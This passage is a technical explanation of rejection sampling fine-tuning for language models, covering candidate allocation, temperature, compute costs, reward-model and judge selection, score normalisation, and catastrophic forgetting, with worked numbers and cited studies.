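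The middle of the range benefits most because the next draw is most likely to give the first correct answer there. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives this probability as (1 − γ)^k · γ after k draws, where γ is the chance that a single answer is correct. After 16 draws, it is below 0.001% for γ = 0.5, because a correct answer has almost certainly appeared already. It is 2.2% for γ = 0.05 and 0.1% for γ = 0.001. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to rejection sampling for mathematics, with repeated sampling passes aimed at difficult problems.

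Chat models need a version that works with reward model scores. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) develops one for best-of-K sampling. It illustrates the principle with two prompts. An answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second, and otherwise earns 0. Drawing 25 answers to each prompt gives an expected total reward of 1.72 for the two best answers. Drawing 10 to each, then using the other 30 draws on whichever prompt has no answer with a reward of 1 yet, raises the expected total to 1.87.

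With real reward models, their method uses the first draws to estimate each prompt's distribution of scores, then assigns the remaining draws one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. They tested 12 pairs of language and reward models on groups of five prompts, with an average of 120 draws per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method beat equal allocation in more than 75% of the groups for every pair and was competitive with equal allocation using 20% more draws.

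The saving would probably be smaller in rejection sampling fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues spent three quarters of their budget on the first stage, so at K = 16 an average of only four draws per prompt would be left to reallocate. Keeping only the best candidate for each prompt also avoids the imbalance that Yao and colleagues set out to correct. Using the same K for every chat prompt is therefore a reasonable default, with extra draws for prompts whose first candidates are all poor.

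### Temperature

The temperature T controls how varied the candidates are. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 1.3 changes them to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

A higher temperature usually spreads the scores more widely but lowers their average, so the best setting depends on K. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at a low temperature, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 at a high one. At K = 4, the best candidate has a higher expected score at the low temperature (2.51 compared with 2.32), but at K = 64 the high temperature gives the higher expected score (3.37 compared with 3.17).

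The best temperature also changes as the policy trains. Touvron and colleagues found that, for a Llama 2-Chat model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward when they drew 10 to 100 samples. They conclude that a developer with limited computation has to readjust the temperature during training. This is likely because training concentrates the policy on fewer answers, so restoring variety requires a higher temperature.

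Dong and colleagues measured how temperature affects the trained model, with K set to 8. Diversity here is the share of two-word sequences in the model's answers that are distinct.

| Temperature | Starting model's best-of-8 score | Score after training | Diversity after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 0.230 |
| 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 0.237 |
| 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 0.263 |

The lowest temperature produced much better winners at the start, but the model trained on them scored only 0.055 higher than the one trained at a temperature of 1.0. Dong and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures may generalise better, since at 0.7 the score on test prompts was much lower than on training prompts. Diversity was 0.250 before training, so only the run at 1.0 increased it. Increasing K to 32 at that temperature raised the score to 2.294, above all three runs in the table, but required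 more generation.

Dong and colleagues warn that a very high temperature may make their starting model produce random symbols and destabilize training, and they recommend inspecting the first set of winners before settling on a value. For non-English prompts, Llama 3's developers tried random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds. High values gave answers that were creative but sometimes switched languages unnaturally, and in the last round the developers fixed the temperature at 0.6.

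### Steering candidates with system prompts

A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, such as a request for short answers. In later rounds, Llama 3's developers added system prompts when drawing candidates, to steer tone, style and formatting. The system prompts varied by skill. For code, the developers asked for readability, documentation, thoroughness and specificity. In a published example, the program written with the system prompt has helpful comments and clearer variable names, and uses less memory than the one written without it.

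Adding an instruction to the prompt when drawing candidates improves all K of them at once. If the policy never writes code comments by default, raising K won't produce a candidate that has them, but a one-sentence instruction can make them common. The developer can then leave the instruction out of the training example, so that the policy learns to write comments without being asked.

Touvron and colleagues used a related technique to make Llama 2-Chat keep following instructions over a long conversation. They attached an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", to every user message when sampling, then kept it only in the first message for training. The model learned to follow an instruction it had seen once, many turns earlier.

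### What the candidates cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, draws K = 16 candidates for each, and the answers average 500 tokens. The policy generates 80 million tokens and the reward model scores all of them, but the winners contain only 5 million. Generation takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Scoring takes the same, and training takes about 6 because it also has to calculate gradients. For a policy and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each, this gives:

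| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 80 million | 2 | 1.28 × 10¹⁸ |
| Scoring | 80 million | 2 | 1.28 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training, one pass | 5 million | 6 | 0.24 × 10¹⁸ |

Generation and scoring together take 10.7 times as much compute as training. If the policy and reward model are the same size and training makes one pass over the winners, the ratio is 2K/3 regardless of the number of prompts or the length of the answers, so it would be 20 for K = 30. Training for two passes would halve the ratio. A smaller reward model also lowers the ratio. Dong and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters for their 7-billion-parameter policy, which would lower the ratio at K = 16 to 7.6.

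The estimate leaves out the tokens in the prompt, which can outnumber those in the answer. In Llama 3's SFT data, the average example had 536 tokens of context, including earlier turns of the conversation, and 310 tokens in the final answer. It also leaves out the time needed to load models, the cost of collecting prompts, and the attention calculation, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer.

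It also treats all operations as equally fast, which they are not. Scoring and training can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel, but generation has to produce them one at a time and read the model's weights from memory again at each step. Generation therefore tends to use the hardware less efficiently, and it takes a larger share of the time than of the FLOP.

### Making generation and scoring cheaper

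Rejection sampling fine-tuning separates generation from training, so the developer can load the policy into software built only for fast generation. Dong and colleagues point out that the developer can add any method of speeding up generation without changing the training step.

Better memory management brings one of the largest gains in efficiency. As a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. A simple system reserves enough memory for the longest possible answer, so most of that memory goes unused when answers are short. PagedAttention, which Llama 3's developers adopted, allocates the cache in small pages as each answer grows, so more answers fit in memory and the hardware can process them together.

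The K candidates for a prompt can also share the memory pages that hold the prompt. With 16 candidates and the average lengths in Llama 3's data, processing the prompt separately for each candidate would require 13,536 tokens in total. Processing it once requires 5,496, or 59% fewer. Llama 3's developers also set a maximum answer length and started a request only when there was enough memory to finish it, which avoided the delay of moving data out of memory partway through. Together, these measures more than doubled generation throughput during rejection sampling.

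A reward model scores answers in batches, and the software pads the shorter answers in each batch to the length of the longest, which wastes computation. Lambert recommends sorting the answers by length first, so that those in each batch are similar in length and need little padding.

Developers can also reduce computation by stopping low-scoring candidates before they are complete. Raman and colleagues cite speculative rejection, a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues that does this. If a developer scored 16 candidates after 100 tokens, stopped the lower half and completed the other eight at 500 tokens each, the policy would generate 4,800 tokens instead of 8,000. The reward model would process 5,600 tokens, including the early check, instead of 8,000, so the total for the two stages would fall by 35%.

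The saving depends on how well the score of an opening predicts the score of the whole answer. Developers normally train reward models on complete answers, and an answer that begins with a careful explanation may score badly until it reaches its conclusion. Early stopping can discard the candidate that would have scored highest, and it favours answers that start well. A developer can measure how often it discards the best candidate by completing all the candidates for a sample of prompts and checking whether the early check would have removed the highest-scoring one.

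## Scoring the candidates and selecting winners

After the policy generates K candidates for a prompt, the scorer has to find the best one. The candidates usually come from one model and may differ only slightly, so a scorer that can distinguish good answers from bad ones in general may still choose poorly among them.

### Choosing a scorer

A scalar reward model is the usual choice for chat, because scoring is cheap and exact ties are rare.

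A language model can also act as a judge. The developer writes an instruction describing a good answer and asks the model to rate each candidate or choose between them. A judge needs no training on comparisons, and the developer can change the criteria by editing the instruction. Lambert writes that judges are cheaper to set up than trained reward models but tend to do worse on tests of scoring.

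Ratings from a judge are often too coarse to pick a winner. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked judges to rate answers from 1 to 10 and found that they tended to give several candidates the same rating. Asking the judge to compare two candidates at a time avoids most ties but takes more calls. With K = 16, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but one mistake can eliminate the best candidate. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate their trained models, they ran each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

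More specific criteria may help. *C2* (2026) describes a reward model that judges answers using rubrics, which are lists of criteria. For each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the reward model chose among 16 answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The chosen answers were correct 47.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a reasoning judge built on the same model without rubrics.

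For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final result with a reference answer or run tests, but these checks can be wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematics checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that tests never cover everything a program might do. If no reference answer exists, the developer can use an outcome reward model, which learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect and estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning.

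A correctness check doesn't rank the answers that pass, so a developer can run the check first and then use a reward model to choose the clearest of them.

### What accuracy tests measure

In an accuracy test, each prompt comes with one better answer and one or more worse ones. The scorer's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives the better answer the highest score. Older tests mostly use pairs of answers, so random guessing gets 50%. RewardBench 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,865 prompts, usually with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets about 25%. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

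The test covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these prompts, a good scorer scores every right answer higher than every wrong one, without large gaps between the right ones.

These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues published, in per cent:

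| Scorer | Type | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, but Gemini scored 12 points higher on mathematics, so the average is a poor guide for a developer whose prompts are mostly of one kind. The judges date from 2025, and newer models may change the ranking.

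Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some affect selection far more than others. Swapping two losing candidates doesn't change the winner, while a rare error about the best answers can do much more harm. Suppose that 5% of a policy's answers to a prompt are excellent, and that the scorer ranks these below all the others but makes no other mistakes. It orders 90.5% of random pairs correctly. But with K = 16, at least one excellent candidate appears 56% of the time, and the scorer almost always picks a worse one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves more generally that a low rate of pairwise errors does not by itself limit how much reward is lost.

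Shang and colleagues studied the same weakness of accuracy in online reinforcement learning, where some errors are harmless and a few even speed up training. Measures that weighted errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

### Whether test results predict the quality of winners

*RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with better test results also gave larger best-of-K gains on code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven benchmarks and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average benchmark result of the answers it chose.

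This is good evidence that the test can rule out weak reward models. It is weaker evidence that the test can choose between two strong ones, because the 113 models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. Six of the seven benchmarks also have checkable answers, unlike most chat prompts. Malik and colleagues did not fine-tune on the selected answers. When they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO instead, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring ones did badly, especially those that started from a post-trained model, such as Llama Instruct, that was different from the policy's.

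Other studies found a much weaker connection between standard measures of a judge's accuracy and its ability to select the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with reference labels supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, which many developers would accept, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 was better at telling which prompts had received good answers than at telling which answer to a prompt was best, and best-of-K relies only on the second ability because it compares answers to the same prompt.

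Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of chosen answers − quality of random answers) / (quality of best answers − quality of random answers)

GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It chose the best-labelled answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Recovery was low partly because it used only about 20 different ratings, so two thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But that set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the gains were less consistent with four candidates. Landesberg took the reference labels as given, so errors in the labels may account for some of the disagreement.

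Tastes that vary between users are even harder to test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models rank on tests of personal preference with how they rank in best-of-K selection. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own test and 0.09 for two others, but these values are very uncertain because they come from only six models. For models that handle images and text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that higher test accuracy did not predict larger or smaller best-of-K gains, and that the set of candidates mattered more.

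A developer can use a public test to shortlist scorers and then compare them on the policy's own candidates. The comparison takes a few hundred prompts with K candidates each, and people to judge the answers. If random candidates average 0.60 on the judges' scale, the best candidates 0.80 and the scorer's choices 0.70, the scorer recovers 50% of the possible gain over a random choice. The comparison matters most when several models supply the candidates, because reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, as Malik and colleagues found.

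### The best per prompt or the best overall

With scores for all the candidates, the developer can keep the best answer to each prompt or pool the answers and keep the best overall. Lambert compares the two rules on a matrix of scores for five prompts with four candidates each:

| Prompt | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Best per prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
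| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules give five training examples. Choosing the best answer for each prompt covers all five prompts, with an average score of 0.76. Choosing the best five answers overall raises the average to 0.78, but includes two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. Lambert warns that the overall rule can favour easy prompts. If prompt 5 is difficult, the policy may miss the training it needs most.

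Dong and colleagues describe a version of the overall rule that takes less compute, drawing only one answer per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring 1/K of them. For a training set of a given size, it needs more prompts than best-of-K but the same number of answers. They mainly used the best answer per prompt because they considered it "meaningless" to compare their reward model's scores across prompts.

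### Why scores for different prompts may not be comparable

Their objection follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model's training uses. Suppose the reward model adds a constant c to the score of every answer to one prompt. The predicted probability that answer a beats answer b becomes

sigmoid((r_a + c) − (r_b + c)) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b)

The constant cancels, so neither the probability nor the training loss changes, and each prompt can have a different constant.

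*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves the same for rankings of any number of answers. It also proves that adding the constant does not change the best policy under a KL penalty. In the KL-regularised target described earlier, the constant multiplies every answer's weight by exp(c / β), and dividing by Z cancels this factor.

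The constant does affect the overall ranking. If the reward model added 0.3 to all the scores for prompt 5, they would become 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward model would fit the annotators' comparisons exactly as well as before, and each prompt would keep the same top-scoring answer. But the five top-scoring answers overall would include two answers to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1.

An absolute threshold has the same problem. A minimum score of 0.65 accepts no answers to prompt 5 in the original matrix and three after the change. A developer who uses this threshold to remove poor answers may instead be removing prompts whose answers the reward model happens to score low.

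In practice the constants aren't completely arbitrary, because the reward model uses the same weights for all prompts. Its scores may partly reflect how good the answers to a prompt are, but the training doesn't enforce this, so the developer would have to check it. Scorers with an absolute scale are better suited to thresholds. A correctness check has the same meaning for every prompt, and so does an outcome reward model's probability if it is accurate. Annotators can also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this can also improve annotation quality, because the answers in such pairs tend to differ more in quality.

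The developer can also remove the constant by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. In Lambert's matrix, the winner for prompt 5 is 0.15 above its prompt's average, while the second answer to prompt 3 is only 0.125 above. The best five overall are then one answer to each prompt. An adjusted score measures how much better an answer is than the policy's usual answer to that prompt, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

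Prompts can be filtered by a minimum margin instead of a minimum score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a candidate that scores 1.1 above the median candidate has a predicted 75% chance of being preferred to it. Requiring the best candidate to have this lead removes prompts whose candidates all score about the same, even if the reward model has added a constant to all their scores.

### Keeping several winners

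A developer with few prompts may want to train on more than one answer to each. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, a tutorial for its training software, describes one setting for the number of candidates and another for the number of winners. Its example draws eight candidates per prompt and keeps one.

If scores are normally distributed, the best four of 16 candidates average 1.20 standard deviations above the mean. Splitting the candidates into four groups of four and keeping the best of each also gives four winners, but they average only 1.03. Ranking all the candidates for a prompt together therefore gives higher-scoring winners than running several small selections. If more prompts are available, though, four prompts with one winner each usually give a more varied training set than one prompt with four winners.

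Extra winners for the same prompt are less useful when they are near-duplicates. Sixteen candidates sampled at a low temperature may include several that differ by only a few words, and if one scores highly, the others probably will too. The developer can go down the ranking and skip any candidate too similar to one already chosen, for instance one that shares most of its word sequences. Checking for duplication across prompts is also useful, because many winners may begin with the same sentence.

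### Correcting for length

Some reward models give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. Developers can correct for this by subtracting a small amount from the score for each token. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a 600-token answer that scores 2.0 falls to 1.4, while a 300-token answer that scores 1.8 falls to 1.5 and is selected. To set the penalty, developers can collect pairs of answers that differ in length but that people consider equally good, then choose the value at which the longer and shorter answers score the same on average.

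A length penalty can do harm if the reward model isn't biased toward long answers, or if a question really needs one. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with K = 8, answers became 11% longer after training at a temperature of 0.7, but less than 1% longer at 1.0. Developers should therefore check whether winners are longer than ordinary candidates before applying a penalty.

### Combining helpfulness and safety

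Helpfulness and safety can conflict when a request is dangerous, because a helpful answer may be unsafe and a safe refusal may be useless. Dong and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 and GPT-4 trained separate reward models for goals like these and combined them with classifiers and written rules. They add that classification errors can make the combined reward noisy.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is a weighted sum. Adding a constant to every candidate's score for a prompt still doesn't change the winner, but rescaling one of the two scores can. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for safety, and answer B scores 2.0 and 0.5. With equal weights, B wins by 2.5 to 2.0. If the safety scores were half as large, A would win by 2.5 to 2.25. Dividing each score by its typical spread among candidates for the same prompt makes the weights easier to interpret.

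A weighted sum can also select an unsafe answer if its helpfulness score is high enough. To prevent this, the developer can first discard unsafe candidates and then rank the rest by helpfulness. Discarding candidates requires an absolute threshold, so a classifier trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe is more suitable than a reward model trained only on comparisons. If all K candidates fail, the developer can leave out the prompt or supply a written answer.

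### Subtracting a KL term

Dong and colleagues also tested a way to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. They replaced the reward r with

r − β · log [p(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where p is the current policy and π is the reference model. Suppose β is 0.01 and one candidate scores 2.0 but has a log ratio of 30, which means that training has made it e³⁰ times as likely. Its adjusted score is 1.7. A candidate that scores 1.8 with a log ratio of 5 has an adjusted score of 1.75 and wins.

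The adjustment has no effect in the first round, when the policy and the reference model are identical. In later rounds, it affects selection only if the log ratio differs between candidates for the same prompt. Calculating that ratio requires running both models on every candidate.

With K = 8 and a temperature of 1.0, Dong and colleagues obtained these results:

| β | Average test score after training |
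|---|---|
| 0 | 2.143 |
| 0.005 | 2.087 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 2.029 |

Larger values of β kept the policy closer to the reference model but lowered the score. Fluency and diversity hardly changed, so the paper recommends the term only to developers who have a specific reason to limit the divergence.

### Testing the scorer against random selection

Fine-tuning can improve the policy even if the scorer didn't help. The policy may have improved because a stronger model supplied the candidates, because a low temperature removed unlikely answers, or because training on mathematics problems taught it the expected format. Training on randomly chosen candidates would bring the same benefits.

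The companion code for Lambert's book includes a random control for each selection rule. It draws and scores one set of candidate answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then uses that set for four training runs. One run trains on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and another trains on the highest-scoring answers overall. The other two runs are their controls, which select answers in the same two ways but at random. Lambert advises comparing each run only with its own control. If selecting by score does no better than selecting at random, either the scorer or the candidates provide no useful signal on those problems.

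If the starting model solves 50% of the test problems, the control 54% and the model trained on winners 55%, four of the five points of improvement have nothing to do with the scorer. The remaining point may be chance, since the difference between two such results on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about two points. Repeating both training runs with different random seeds gives a more reliable answer. Both runs should use the same number of examples, the same number of updates and the same settings otherwise.

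The control needs a measure of quality other than the reward model that selected the winners, because evaluating both models with that reward model would give the one trained on winners an unfair advantage. GSM8K has correct answers to check against, but for chat the developer needs human judges or at least a different scorer.

### Reading winners beside losers

Before training, the developer should also compare some of the selected answers with rejected ones. For about 100 prompts, a reader can look at the winner and a random losing candidate, in random order and without the scores, and say which is better and why. If readers choose the winner 60 times out of 100, the true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so a sample this small reveals only large problems. The readers' reasons are often more useful than the count because they show what the scorer is rewarding.

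Prompts with the largest margins and prompts where two scorers disagree deserve extra attention. So do features that are common among winners but rare among losers, such as headings or a particular opening phrase. In an early experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model favoured answers with emoji and the symbol "#". They noticed the problem when the diversity of the selected answers fell quickly, and fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before fine-tuning.

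## Fine-tuning on the winners and repeating the cycle

The developer trains the policy on the selected winners with the ordinary SFT loss. With one winner yᵢ for each of M prompts xᵢ, the loss is

loss = − (1/M) Σ log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), for i = 1 … M

where π_θ is the policy with weights θ. This is the same token-by-token loss as before, averaged over the prompts.

### How the loss fits the best-of-K distribution

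The winners for a prompt follow the best-of-K distribution π_K. The expected loss on that prompt is therefore

− Σ π_K(y | x) · log π_θ(y | x) = KL(π_K ‖ π_θ) + H(π_K)

summed over all answers y. H(π_K) is the entropy of the winners, which measures how varied they are. Training doesn't change it, so any fall in the expected loss is a fall in the divergence. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give this identity for SFT in general, and *BOND* applies it to best-of-K. Researchers call a divergence with the target distribution first, as here, the forward KL.

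In the three-answer example, the starting policy has an expected loss of 1.41 on best-of-4 winners. Entropy accounts for 0.85 of this and the divergence for the other 0.56. Even a perfect fit would leave a loss of 0.85, so the loss on new winners should not approach zero.

Forward KL weights each answer by how often it wins, so it penalises a model more for missing winners than for still producing poor answers. The table compares two possible results of training on best-of-4 winners.

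| | Poor | Fair | Good | Mean score | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.0625 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 2.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.076 | 0.106 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 2.74 | 0.101 | 0.073 |

Policy A has the lower SFT loss, although it gives the poor answer three times as often as best-of-4 does. Policy B has a higher mean score, but it gives the poor and fair answers less often than best-of-4 does, and forward KL penalises that even when those answers are mediocre. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_K), weights answers by how often the policy gives them, and B fits better by that measure.

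### Training on one winner per prompt

The expected loss is calculated as if each prompt had unlimited winners, but most developers have only one per prompt. The loss on a prompt then reaches zero only if the policy gives that single answer every time. In the example, best-of-4 selects the fair answer 35% of the time, and when it does, a policy that memorised that answer would never give the good one.

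On the first pass through the data, all the winners are new to the policy, so the updates move it towards the best-of-K distribution on average. Later passes repeat the same winners, so part of the fall in the loss comes from memorisation. A developer can measure this by holding out the winners for a few hundred prompts. If the loss on these stops falling while the training loss continues to fall, more passes only make the policy memorise its training set.

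Most published runs make two passes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) largely followed the recipe of Dong and colleagues with a smaller model. Chen and colleagues used newer models but selected answers with a correctness check, so their settings are a weaker guide for chat. Their column describes single-round runs.

| | Dong and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
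|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-7B after SFT | OpenLLaMA-3B after SFT | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Selection | Best of 8, 16 or 32 | Best of 32 | All correct answers out of 5 |
| Prompts per round | 2,048 | 2,048 | 10,000 to 13,000 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest |
| Passes per round | 2 | 2 | 2 |
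| Rounds | 10 to 18, fewer with larger K | 10 | 1 |

Lin and colleagues updated the weights after every 32 winners, so a round of two passes over 2,048 winners took only 128 updates. Ten rounds took 1,280 updates and used 20,480 winners, selected from 655,360 candidates.

The learning rate matters as much as the number of passes. Chen and colleagues compared rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ over 2 and 10 passes. The lower rate did less damage to the model's other abilities but didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more passes.

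### Continuing from the current model or starting again

In Dong and colleagues' method, each round continues from the previous round's weights. Lin and colleagues do the same, and report that drawing candidates from the current model is far more sample-efficient than always drawing them from the starting model.

Meta used a different design for Llama 2-Chat. For each new version, it drew candidates from the latest version but restarted training from the base model.

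Continuing from the previous round's model takes less training than starting again each round on all the winners so far. If a developer runs ten rounds with 2,048 winners each and makes one pass per round, continuing trains on 20,480 answers in total, while starting again trains on 112,640. The relative difference in total compute is smaller, because generation and scoring use most of it. With K = 16 and a reward model the same size as the policy, starting again raises the compute for the whole run by about 39%.

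Restarting each round from the base model prevents small training errors from building up in the weights, but the data must then contain everything the model should learn beyond what the base model learned. Up to the third version of Llama 2-Chat, the developers trained each version only on winners from the version before. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. This is likely because the second version's winners included few good rhymes, and the third version, restarted from the base model, had no other examples to learn from.

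From the next version on, the developers added the best samples from all earlier versions, and they say this solved the problem. They had noticed the problem by reading the model's answers, so its size is unknown.

Pooling old and new winners is difficult because weaker policies generated the old ones and an older reward model may have scored them. The developer can rescore the whole pool with the current reward model and keep an old winner only if it still outscores the new candidates for its prompt.

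### When to retrain the reward model

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers from an earlier policy. As the policy improves, its candidates become less like those answers and often more like one another, which makes them harder to rank. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they considered one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, which is barely above chance.

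For each version, Meta's developers collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, trained new reward models on them, and scored candidates with the best reward model available at the time. This is expensive. A developer with less money can check whether it is necessary by having annotators compare pairs of candidates from the current policy and measuring how often the existing reward model's scores match their choices. If they match clearly less often than on the original test set, the reward model needs retraining before the next round. With 1,000 comparisons in each set, a drop of less than about four percentage points could be chance.

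### When to stop

Dong and colleagues used the same reward model throughout and considered training finished when its score stayed about the same for three rounds in a row. This rule is easy to apply, but it relies entirely on the reward model, whose score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

The policy can also lose abilities that the reward model does not measure. Over Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of best-of-32, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily as the score rose, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. A developer who monitored only the common-sense questions would have noticed the damage late. It is therefore better to run varied benchmarks after each round and to stop when the losses outweigh the gain in answer quality.

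### Forgetting

Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, or the alignment tax when alignment training causes it. Lin and colleagues studied it mainly in rejection sampling fine-tuning. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B on shared ChatGPT conversations, then ran the rounds on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They compared the model before and after on four question-answering benchmarks, two reading-comprehension benchmarks and French-to-English translation.

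They then tried to reduce the loss in several ways:

- stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds
- penalising changes to the weights
- training small added matrices instead of all the weights
- penalising changes to the model's predictions
- averaging the weights of the models before and after training.

To combine most of these with the rounds, they ran rejection sampling until the score levelled off and pooled the winning responses from all the rounds. They then trained the starting model on this pool, with the remedy added.

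All the remedies preserved some ability at the cost of some reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off against nearly every alternative. It needs no further training, only the calculation

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

for each averaged weight, where θ₀ is the value before the rounds and θ the value after. A weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52 when α = 0.2. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduced forgetting without lowering alignment performance. By their formula, this setting keeps 80% of the starting weights, and it would be surprising if so small a share of the trained model kept the whole gain. Because averaging is so cheap, a developer can test the full range from 0 to 1.

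The effect differs between layers. Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark results. Lin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task rely on similar low-level features, such as good representations of words, so the two sets of weights complement each other there. They developed a version that divides the layers into three blocks and fits a separate α for each, while holding the average of the three fixed. It gave a better trade-off than a single α after best-of-32 training. They also applied it to two published 7-billion-parameter chat models, with these results:

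| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight numbers went up, but mostly by small amounts. The developers had trained these two models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so the table is only indirect evidence about training on winners.

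### Fresh answers and forgetting

More recent work suggests that forgetting depends heavily on the source of the training answers. Chen and colleagues trained models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on others, including mathematics and safety tests. They compared SFT on the model's own correct answers (drawn once before training), SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the online algorithm GRPO. The table gives the drop in percentage points after training on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown).

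| Model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Own answers, drawn once | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| | Larger model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
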